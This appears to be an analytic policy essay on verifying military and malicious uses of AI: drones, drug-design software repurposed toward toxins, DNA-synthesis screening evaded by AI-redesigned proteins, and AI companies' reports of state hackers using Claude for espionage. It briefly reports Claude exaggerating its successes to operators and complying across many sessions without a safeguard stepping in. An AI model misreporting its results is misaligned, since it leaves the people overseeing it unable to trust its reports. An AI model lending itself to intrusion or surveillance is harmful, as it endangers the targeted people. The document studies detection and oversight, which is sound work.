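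Selective publication can make a system look more or less capable than it is. Jing'an's B-2 claims made its system look better than it was, while Verkkouutiset thinks MizarVision's sources deliberately reduced the quality of the published images to hide what the satellites could do.

A procurement request is evidence only of what a military wants. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA had specified DeepSeek for a cyberwarfare training facility, with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) notes that the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used the model. The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed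 a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

### American companies, seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could apply the same test to American companies and would find their military ties easier to document. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Their combined ceilings exceed the total value of the Chinese contracts that CSET could add up, but the comparison is rough because actual spending may fall below the ceilings and both militaries have classified contracts. As with the Chinese companies, the contracts are evidence that the companies have military customers, but they do not prove that the government directs the companies' other work.

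The images that companies publish are just as suggestive. Western satellite companies have released images of Russian, Chinese and North Korean military sites, often with newspapers. Vantor limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating. In November 2026 the US government asked private satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East, fearing that Iran would use them to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Washington has good reasons for the request, but from Beijing it looks as if these companies photograph America's rivals and protect its forces when the government asks. Nobody has found a comparable request from Beijing to MizarVision.

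Chinese companies have also begun to publish images of American sites. In June 2026 Chang Guang released satellite photographs of the Nvidia and Apple headquarters in California and called them "routine satellite news" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). The images are harmless in themselves, but they could also be a message, since the company is under US sanctions.

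The Chinese military treated American chatbots as military technology early on. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the military's newspaper explained how the chatbot could help analysts in peacetime and write battlefield reports in war. In 2024 a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science described American experiments, including a Pentagon project on using generative AI to analyze public information. Another Chinese paper that year considered how American forces might use generative AI to support "decapitation" operations, which kill or capture an enemy's leaders. Since then American forces have captured Maduro, and American and Israeli strikes have killed Iran's supreme leader. Chinese officials who had read that paper could easily have assumed that generative AI supported these operations, whatever part it actually played.

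The House committees examined Chinese military records alongside documents from American companies that use some of the same families of Chinese models. The same open-weight model, with identical parameters, may be answering customers in the United States and drafting reports for a PLA unit.

### Drones with a change of software

Benign and malicious uses of drones are also hard to tell apart, even though an inspector can physically examine a drone. The PLA has published requests for drones made by DJI, whose products photographers and farmers use, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. An inspector could count the aircraft but could not tell from them whether a person or a program was choosing the targets.

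Suppose a drone's software detects a tank on camera and gives the identification a confidence of 92 percent. In one mode, it draws a box around the tank and waits for the pilot to approve an attack. In another, it attacks whenever its confidence passes 90 percent. The aircraft, camera, processor and warhead are the same in both modes, and the difference may be a single setting. Even an inspector who read all the software would learn only which mode was on that day. This is an extreme form of the speed-of-conversion problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

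Inspection could still show that a drone cannot select targets by itself, if it has no processor capable of recognizing them, or that it has no pilot in flight, if it has no radio link or cable. But most drones of interest have both a capable processor and a link, because armies want a link for normal use and software that can take over when an enemy jams it.

Watching drones in battle gives only limited evidence of whether AI is controlling them. If a drone keeps attacking while its radio is jammed, software may be in control. But a pilot may be steering it through a fiber-optic cable, as both sides have done in Ukraine, or may have chosen the target before losing contact. The victim can often establish what the drone hit, but usually not whether a person or software chose the target.

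### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, but the governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

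The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers but has no inspectors. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles for autonomous weapons that rely on governments to check their own conduct, for example by reviewing whether each new weapon would be legal to use. Earlier drafts of possible rules also focused on measures that each government would apply to its own forces, namely human control, testing, training, and limits on where a weapon may operate and what it may be used against.

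Some of these rules would be much easier to check than others. If the text banned autonomous attacks on people, or limited such weapons to certain areas, a wreck in the wrong place would be evidence of a violation, though the accused state could reply that a pilot had been flying the drone. A requirement for human control would be harder to check, because compliance depends on what an operator did at a screen, perhaps hundreds of miles from the target.

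Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who favor a ban, proposed a partial remedy in 2013. Armed forces would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. If a strike was later disputed, the state could produce the record, and others could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The idea resembles the sealed logs that Daley wants for data centers and has a similar weakness. The records could help an honest state clear itself, but a dishonest one could stage the operator's approval or deny that the drone was its own.

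The negotiators can also leave out verification, as the states that drafted the Biological Weapons Convention did. That would be riskier for drones than it seemed for biological weapons in 1972, because armies already want autonomy, which keeps a drone useful when its radio link fails. Every state would therefore have a reason to suspect the others of switching autonomy on.

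## Drug-design software that can also propose poisons

Like the drones, drug-design software can go from civilian to military use with a small change of settings. The best-known demonstration grew out of a conference series that Switzerland has run since 2014 on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons (described in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). For the 2021 meeting, the organizers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, to talk about how somebody might misuse its methods. The company's researchers later wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us".

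Drug-discovery software scores candidate molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts are toxic. Researchers preparing a talk made the software reward toxicity instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, puts the time at under six hours. The proposals included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and three coauthors published the result in March 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details.

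### What the demonstration proved

The demonstration showed that redirecting such software is easy. A search for medicines has to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, and a search for poisons needs the same predictions. From outside, the two runs would look alike because the same computer would do the same kind of work for the same few hours.

The run was also far below any compute threshold that governments have discussed. Even sixteen H100s working for six hours would perform only about 1.4 × 10^20 operations (16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 21,600 seconds). That is roughly a seventieth of the level at which the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would start to monitor training.

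An inspector who could read the program's settings would see what it was searching for, which is more than the parameters of a general-purpose model would reveal. But the settings would not prove a hostile purpose, because toxicologists also look for poisons to write safety rules, and defense laboratories do so to prepare detectors and treatments.

The company neither made nor tested any of the new molecules, so the demonstration did not prove that anybody could make them or that they would be as poisonous as the software predicted. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply written the month after the paper, called the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough such weapons. This is a fair objection to the more excited headlines, because if governments already know of many deadly chemicals and very few people make them,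 a shortage of ideas was probably never the main obstacle.

Urbina and his coauthors also worried that someone could get such a molecule made. They pointed out that many companies make molecules to order and that few, if any, checks would stop a company from making a new and extremely toxic chemical.

### Where the traces return

A proposed molecule is only a line in a file, and making it takes ingredients, equipment and skill. Buying the ingredients and equipment leaves records. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, relies heavily on this. The convention lists dangerous chemicals and some of the precursors used to make them. Governments declare the plants that handle the listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit those plants.

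OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a group of expert advisers, lists the barriers that have held back the illegal production of chemical weapons: access to precursors, specialized equipment, supply chains, and practical knowledge that chemists gain mostly by solving problems in the lab. Software that plans how to make a molecule can lower the last barrier, but it does not supply the chemicals.

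For biological threats, the comparable checkpoint is the order for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Most large suppliers compare each order with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it.

A match alone doesn't prove malicious use, because vaccine researchers have good reason to order the same sequences. But a supplier, unlike an analyst with a satellite photograph, can ask the customer who wants the DNA and why, call the customer's institution, and refuse to ship until it gets a convincing answer. This is one of the few indicators in the cases so far that bear directly on use.

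These checks work better against individuals and small groups than against governments. A state with its own chemical industry and DNA laboratories doesn't have to buy from a company that asks questions. The Soviet Union kept up a large biological weapons program in violation of a treaty that had no inspectors. To find a program like that, an agency would still need to look for plants, staff and purchases of heavy equipment.

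### Testing the DNA screeners

Screening software recognizes a dangerous sequence by its resemblance to one in a database. AI tools for designing proteins can weaken this method because they can propose a protein that they predict will work like a dangerous one but whose sequence looks unfamiliar.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, prepared a test for an AI safety workshop with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker. They used AI to redesign one toxin and submitted the altered sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed screening (The Tech, 2025). At the workshop, a White House biosecurity official suggested that they should probably not distribute their paper.

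Two years later, Wittmann, Horvitz and ten coauthors published a much larger study in Science, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The screening software had missed thousands of altered sequences. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and in a second trial the updated programs caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

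The improvement is large, but the 2023 and 2025 results are not directly comparable. The first test used variants of a single toxin, while the 97 percent covers only the sequences ranked most dangerous in the larger study. It is also unclear how much the remaining 3 percent matters. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the proteins would work, and some that passed might be harmless.

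*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), a follow-up study, put the four repaired programs through a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other ways of screening. One scientist, in comments on the Science study collected by the Science Media Centre, gave as a reason that companies can already screen for known proteins of concern, but predicting which newly invented proteins would be dangerous is much harder. Screeners have no reference sample for a toxin that doesn't exist yet, unlike the scientists who identified the Soviet debris in 1949.

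When the researchers found a weakness in the screening, a few software makers could fix it for many suppliers at once, but nobody could have made a similar fix to all the copies of protein-design software already on people's computers.

### Who has to screen

For most of its history, nucleic acid screening in the United States has been voluntary. The government issued guidance in 2010, industry updated its own standards in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Under an April 2024 framework, scientists with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement missed its deadline by 15 months.

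In the meantime, suppliers had to rely on one another's good behavior. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, calls this "an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that screens.

AI developers also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis, in an open letter of 3 June 2026 reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter warned that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from obtaining biological weapons. The AI companies have an interest in this solution because the cost would fall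 mainly on DNA suppliers. That doesn't make it wrong, and many suppliers want the same law.

The White House addressed AI and biology twice in the second half of 2026. In July it issued a policy on high-risk research in the life sciences that calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). On 5 November it published the new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, sets out the main requirements in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

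- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, run orders through screening software that the standards agency NIST has tested, and keep records for at least eight years.
- The screening services must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized.

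Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

For intelligence purposes, the reporting rule may be the most useful part. A supplier that turns down a suspicious order without reporting it protects only itself, whereas reporting it to the FBI gives analysts an indicator they can compare with others.

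The policy applies only to people who take federal money, and a future president could withdraw it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening is only one measure among many, and that governments should also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals.

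Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty to suppliers regardless of who their customers are. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to write the rules (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). California is considering its own law, and Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing similar efforts. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States, even without a treaty.

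*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. The targets are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applied to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be recognized about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

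But a person with bad intentions would not choose a supplier at random, so the real figure depends on what outsiders know about each one. The group therefore also wants policies and company disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that nobody can easily tell which suppliers are lax. This is unusual in arms control, where more openness normally makes an agreement easier to check. Governments would need to know which suppliers fail the tests without publishing the list.

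### What the chemical weapons watchdog has done

The OPCW held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and then appointed 15 experts from 14 countries, whose report of March 2026 makes 16 recommendations. Several are for the OPCW to use AI itself, for example to find inconsistencies in the declarations that governments submit. The experts also suggest that the organization use drug-design software much as Urbina and his colleagues did, to find dangerous chemicals that the convention's lists don't yet cover. Such a search would be hard to distinguish from one done for a weapons program.

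The OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI. The experts therefore recommend that it keep a current list of companies and open-source projects that offer software for planning chemical synthesis, and talk to them about the risks. They also want a list of indicators of misuse that national authorities could watch for. They suggest four to begin with:

| Possible indicator | Who might notice it | Innocent explanation |
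|---|---|---|
| Someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason | Chemical suppliers, customs officers, inspectors | Poor paperwork, or research that an official doesn't recognize |
| Unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis-planning service | The company that runs the service | Toxicology, or a student's curiosity |
| Anonymous access for sensitive queries | The same company | A drug company hiding its plans from competitors |
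| Rapid development of new precursors | Suppliers, contract laboratories | Ordinary drug development |

The last two columns are not from the OPCW, but they show why the first indicator is the strongest. The other three would also fit a busy drug company, and there are far more drug companies than secret weapons programs. Two of the four indicators are available only to companies that host the software on their own servers, so they would miss anyone who runs an open-source tool privately. Companies that offer chatbots have the same limitation.

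### Laboratories for hire

If every dangerous design has to pass through a laboratory, governments might not need to monitor the software at all, but this safeguard could weaken as AI gives better laboratory advice. Evidence from 2025 gives some support to relying on the laboratory barrier. In a trial by the research group Active Site, chatbots did not help novices working in a real laboratory. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND later analyzed the transcripts and found that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. So the novices were held back by bad advice as well as by their lack of hands-on skill, and better models can correct the advice. By mid-2026 AI systems were outscoring virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures.

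Automation may also reduce the need for skill. In a cloud laboratory, customers design an experiment through a website, and robots carry it out in the company's building. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses each result to choose the next experiment. The customer of a cloud laboratory never handles or buys the materials, and the OPCW's experts warn that watching purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a "partial picture". Suppliers deal with the laboratory, a large and respectable customer, and can't tell whose experiment the materials are for.

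Benchtop DNA machines also spread production. DNA Script, which makes them, advertises a shift from central suppliers to local production and has signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. DNA suppliers are dispersed too. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 percent of them are in China and argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can undo the work of the rest.

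These changes move the physical checkpoint but don't remove it. A cloud laboratory's operator still buys the chemicals, and its records link each experiment to a customer. That could make the operator a better source than a chemical wholesaler, who sees a purchase but not how the chemicals are used. For that to work, the operator has to keep the records, verify customers and review their requests, which is why the OPCW's experts recommend access controls and logs of submitted jobs. RAND researchers have identified 15 organizations that run cloud laboratories, few enough for governments to approach individually. The OPCW's experts add that automated laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research, so there is time to set rules before they become common.

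A harder problem is that suppliers are dispersed, so no government can regulate all of them. ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China put DNA screening on the agenda of their talks on AI. Screening would place little burden on AI developers, and neither government has a strong reason to want dangerous sequences sold without checks. An agreement on screening should also be easier to verify than a promise about software, because inspectors could send a supplier a test order and see whether it asked any questions.

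## Spies and hackers as customers of AI companies

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers often knows what customers are using it for, because they type in what they want done and sometimes why. This is more direct evidence of use than a satellite or power meter can give. AI companies have used it to find spies and hackers among their customers, but usually only after looking at an account's activity as a whole, since most single requests resembled ordinary work.

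### The hacking campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into other organizations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

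The operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude at once. Some copies listed the services running on a target's network, and others tested those services for weak points, tried stolen passwords, or sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

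Companies pay security testers to do most of these things to their own networks, and the testers use the same freely available tools that GTG-1002 used. A test differs from a break-in because the network's owner has agreed to it in a contract with the tester. Anthropic can't see that contract, and it can't tell from a request to list the services on a server whether the server's owner has agreed.

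The group's sustained pace of work triggered detection. At its peak, the software sent thousands of requests, several a second. Claude was also reading far more text than it wrote, which suggested that it was going through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Speed alone would have been a weak indicator, because honest testers automate their work too. The list of targets was harder to explain as legitimate testing, because few testing companies would have contracts with so many large companies and government agencies, in several countries, at the same time.

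Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations and the authorities. The company did not publish its evidence that the group was Chinese or worked for a state, so outsiders have to take that on trust. It did report that Claude often exaggerated its successes, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, and that the operators had to check its results, which makes the campaign look less impressive.

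### Navy ships and Uyghur soldiers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a user linked to Iran asked Claude to help collect and analyze public information about US Navy ships in the region. The user built a program to compile the material into targeting handbooks. The material included the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, a list of websites that exposed naval movements, and the names of American personnel taken from the captions of official photographs.

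Hobbyists look up transponder codes every day, commodity traders search satellite images for tankers, and journalists collect names from captions. Several Chinese companies sell military analysis of similar public data. The handbooks revealed the purpose because they combined these sources and recommended targets. The user also asked for research into known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals and control equipment, which someone who only wanted to track ships would not need. The same account had been used to design parts of a mass-surveillance system for the Iranian state. Anthropic banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities.

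The second operation targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in northwestern China. Some had recently joined the new Syrian army, and the Chinese government regards their units as terrorist groups. The operator, who worked in Chinese and apparently knew no Arabic, used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, checked that the wording sounded natural and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator offered to pay some people for reports on the units.

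An aid worker or a journalist might also ask for a message in Syrian Arabic, and market researchers also sort large numbers of online comments. This operation stood out because the operator singled out people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, and only somebody working with China's domestic security services could pressure them through those relatives. The operator had also drafted bids to supply surveillance systems to Chinese government offices. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than an agency acting directly.

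Anthropic's published evidence shows how investigators could judge an account's purpose once they were looking at it, but the company has not said what first drew its attention to either operation among millions of accounts.

### What an account reveals

Other cases from the September report show which patterns investigators use, and how each can mislead:

- **Accounts.** Two operations linked to Chinese security agencies reached Claude through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Innocent strangers also share VPN exits.
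- **Volume.** A Chinese operation processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and turned them into briefings for officials. Anthropic took the steady output as a sign of a bureaucracy, though a press-monitoring company would produce something similar.
- **Timing.** A network of fake news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Newspapers that buy stories from the same agency can do that too.
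- **Targets.** A Chinese defense researcher built software for planning attacks on air defenses, then changed its standard example to 12 sites in Taiwan. Planners and historians in other countries simulate the same war.
- **Slips.** Iranian propagandists hid their location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and then named their employers and jobs in conversation. People can lie about that, so investigators compared the names with public sources.

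One team can also mix innocent and hostile work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary programming.

These patterns are becoming more important because older ones are becoming less useful. Antivirus programs recognize malicious software by signatures, much as the 1949 filters revealed bomb debris. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its software and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Analysts also used to group attacks by shared tools and attribute each group to one actor. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to become much harder, after the security company Bitdefender described a Chinese espionage group that uses AI to expand its stock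 of malware. Anthropic also says that an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, since lone criminals now run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people.

Staff numbers are also a weaker clue to the scale of an intelligence operation that uses AI. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence operation that went from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. A smaller staff gives foreign agencies fewer people to recruit as informants, so the company whose model does the work may be one of the few outsiders that know about the operation.

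### Finding flaws in Firefox

In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 security flaws. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found all of them. An older model had led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

Defenders and attackers both begin by finding a flaw. Mozilla's engineers then repair it, whereas an attacker writes a program to exploit it, which takes further skill. Anyone can read Firefox's code, so a request to look for flaws in it could come from Mozilla, a student or a spy agency. An AI company that watched only this first step could not tell them apart.

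Anthropic dealt with the problem by choosing its customers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to only a handful of organizations. The same article says Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself.

Mozilla thinks that making flaws easier to find will favor defenders in the long run. Until now an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw, while the defender had to find them all. If a model can find every flaw that a skilled person could, the attacker's months of work lose much of their value. Mozilla saw no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found, and it argues that the number of flaws in a program is finite.

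Nguyen, in *Scaling Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, is less sure, because organizations designed their procedures for installing software fixes around the speed at which people work. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic found criminals racing to use such flaws before victims had updated. Firefox can send fixes to its users within days, but many hospitals and factories run software that nobody updates for years, so Mozilla's argument is much stronger for browsers than for such software.

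### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate test for malicious users would mostly flag innocent ones, because malicious users are so rare. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 10,000 are malicious. A test flags 99 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

- malicious users flagged: 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900
- innocent users flagged: 999,990,000 × 0.001 = 999,990
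- malicious share of those flagged: 9,900 ÷ 1,009,890 ≈ 1 percent

At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged accounts would take about 84 people a full year, and 99 of every 100 accounts would turn out to be harmless.

Testing single requests would produce even more false alarms. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was handling over 2 billion requests a day in 2025. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 2 million false alarms a day.

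Further indicators can reduce the list quickly. Suppose the company next checks the flagged accounts for links to accounts it has already banned, and then looks at whom they target. The rates below are invented, like those for the first test:

| Test | Malicious users it flags | Innocent users it flags | Malicious users left | Innocent users left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of requests | 99% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
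| Links to banned accounts | 90% | 1% | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% |
| Choice of targets | 80% | 1% | 7,128 | 100 | 99% |

The calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before any test, the odds that a user is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. Each test multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 990 for the first test, 90 for the second and 80 for the third. Multiplying the starting odds by all three numbers gives odds of about 71 to 1 that a user who fails all three tests is malicious. However, 2,872 of the 10,000 malicious users, more than a quarter, pass at least one test and are missed.

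This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that innocent users flagged by one are no more likely than other innocent users to be flagged by the next. Security testers would break that assumption, because they ask about hacking, which triggers the first test, and send requests quickly and at odd hours, so a second test based on volume would flag many of them again. If the second test flagged half of the innocent users flagged by the first, about 500,000 would remain, and the malicious share would rise only from 1 percent to just under 2. Links to banned accounts are a better second test because they have little to do with a person's job.

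The right number of tests also depends on what happens to a flagged user. A user who wrongly loses an account can appeal, but a false alarm between states could start a conflict. A company can therefore act on weaker evidence if it only slows an account or asks the customer a question, and wait for stronger evidence before it bans anyone or calls the police.

### What the company can't see

All of this requires a company that runs the model. With an open-weight model there is no account to watch, so there is no data for the calculation above. Rescorla adds that a developer cannot take back a model after publishing it. Users of open-weight models, however, have to supply their own computers and accept somewhat weaker results.

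Several operations in the September report already relied partly on tools outside Anthropic's control. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes dossiers on their owners for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work, but the system runs on local models and stayed in use. The Chinese researcher who planned for Taiwan ran a private model alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had also built simulation tools that worked without it.

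A company also sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could see only how Claude was used, and it found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams. In the Uyghur case, Anthropic saw the profiles, but the operator had collected the messages elsewhere. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. A tip from OpenAI about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to a network in Kenya that produced fake grassroots political posts.

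Intelligence agencies mostly learn of such cases if a company decides to tell them. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", and it decides when that is. A company may want to report a case because a public ban makes its safeguards look effective, or keep quiet because the case also shows that spies got past them. Anthropic has admitted failures, including a Chinese case in which Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

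Independent evidence supports some of the reports. Anthropic identified a company building tools to profile Iranians on social media. The company's methods closely matched a product brochure that journalists found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a technique that the Russian espionage group used against hotel guests. Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of the other cases, and American agencies are unlikely to get similar reports from Chinese developers.

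If AI companies had to report flagged users, as DNA screening services will soon have to report flagged orders, the number of innocent people reported would depend heavily on how many tests came first. In the example above, companies would send the authorities the names of a million innocent people if they reported after the first test, and about 100 if they reported after the third.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

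A spy who runs an open-weight model still needs computers, and many people rent them. American officials have therefore tried to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers. According to Fortune (2024), the companies would also have had to reveal those customers' names and internet addresses and report suspicious activity. Another provision covered the training of large AI models that hackers could use.

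The government has not enacted the rule, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists as proposed. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order, which Federal Register (2026) still lists among the measures under a national emergency that the president extended in March. But the provision on AI training drew on a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

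A narrower rule arrived in November 2026, after Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had rented them in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that sellers of advanced chips now have to find out whom a foreign data center serves and who owns those customers. They need a license if the data center gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. A data center's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign against the seller. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train models for such companies.

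The threshold is far below the roughly 10,000 H100s that a satellite can recognize, so the rule should reveal customers that satellite images cannot. But it doesn't cover chips rented inside the United States, and a hacker can run an open-weight model on far fewer than 758 chips. The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that export controls did not cover renting computing power. A bill to give the bureau that authority has not become law.

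Critics of the 2024 proposal doubted that identity checks would catch the users of most concern. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts to get into American infrastructure networks. ITIF also warned that paperwork would take money and attention away from finding attacks. The September report describes a case that supports ITIF's argument. Criminals stole one victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others, and even a perfect identity check would have shown only the key's honest owner.

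Supporters of identity checks can reply that the checks are useful even if they don't stop every spy. Spies who get past them have to steal or invent an identity, which takes effort and can leave a trail that connects one operation to the next. This is a reasonable argument for using checks as one indicator among several, but a weak one for relying on them to keep states out.

### The cost to everyone else's privacy

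The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed rule was too broad and would harm users who value the privacy of sensitive information. To know which customers are foreign, a cloud company would have to check all of them. It would then hold a large file of identity records that thieves would want.

Monitoring conversations is more intrusive. People ask chatbots about their health, their money and their marriages, and Rescorla notes that the companies often store these conversations indefinitely. The logs can leak, and courts can demand them, as when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million chat logs in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. The surveillance cases also suggest how governments could misuse monitoring. Chinese and Iranian agencies used Claude to search social media for signs of dissent, and a government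 could order an AI company to search private conversations for the same signs, using a system built to detect espionage.

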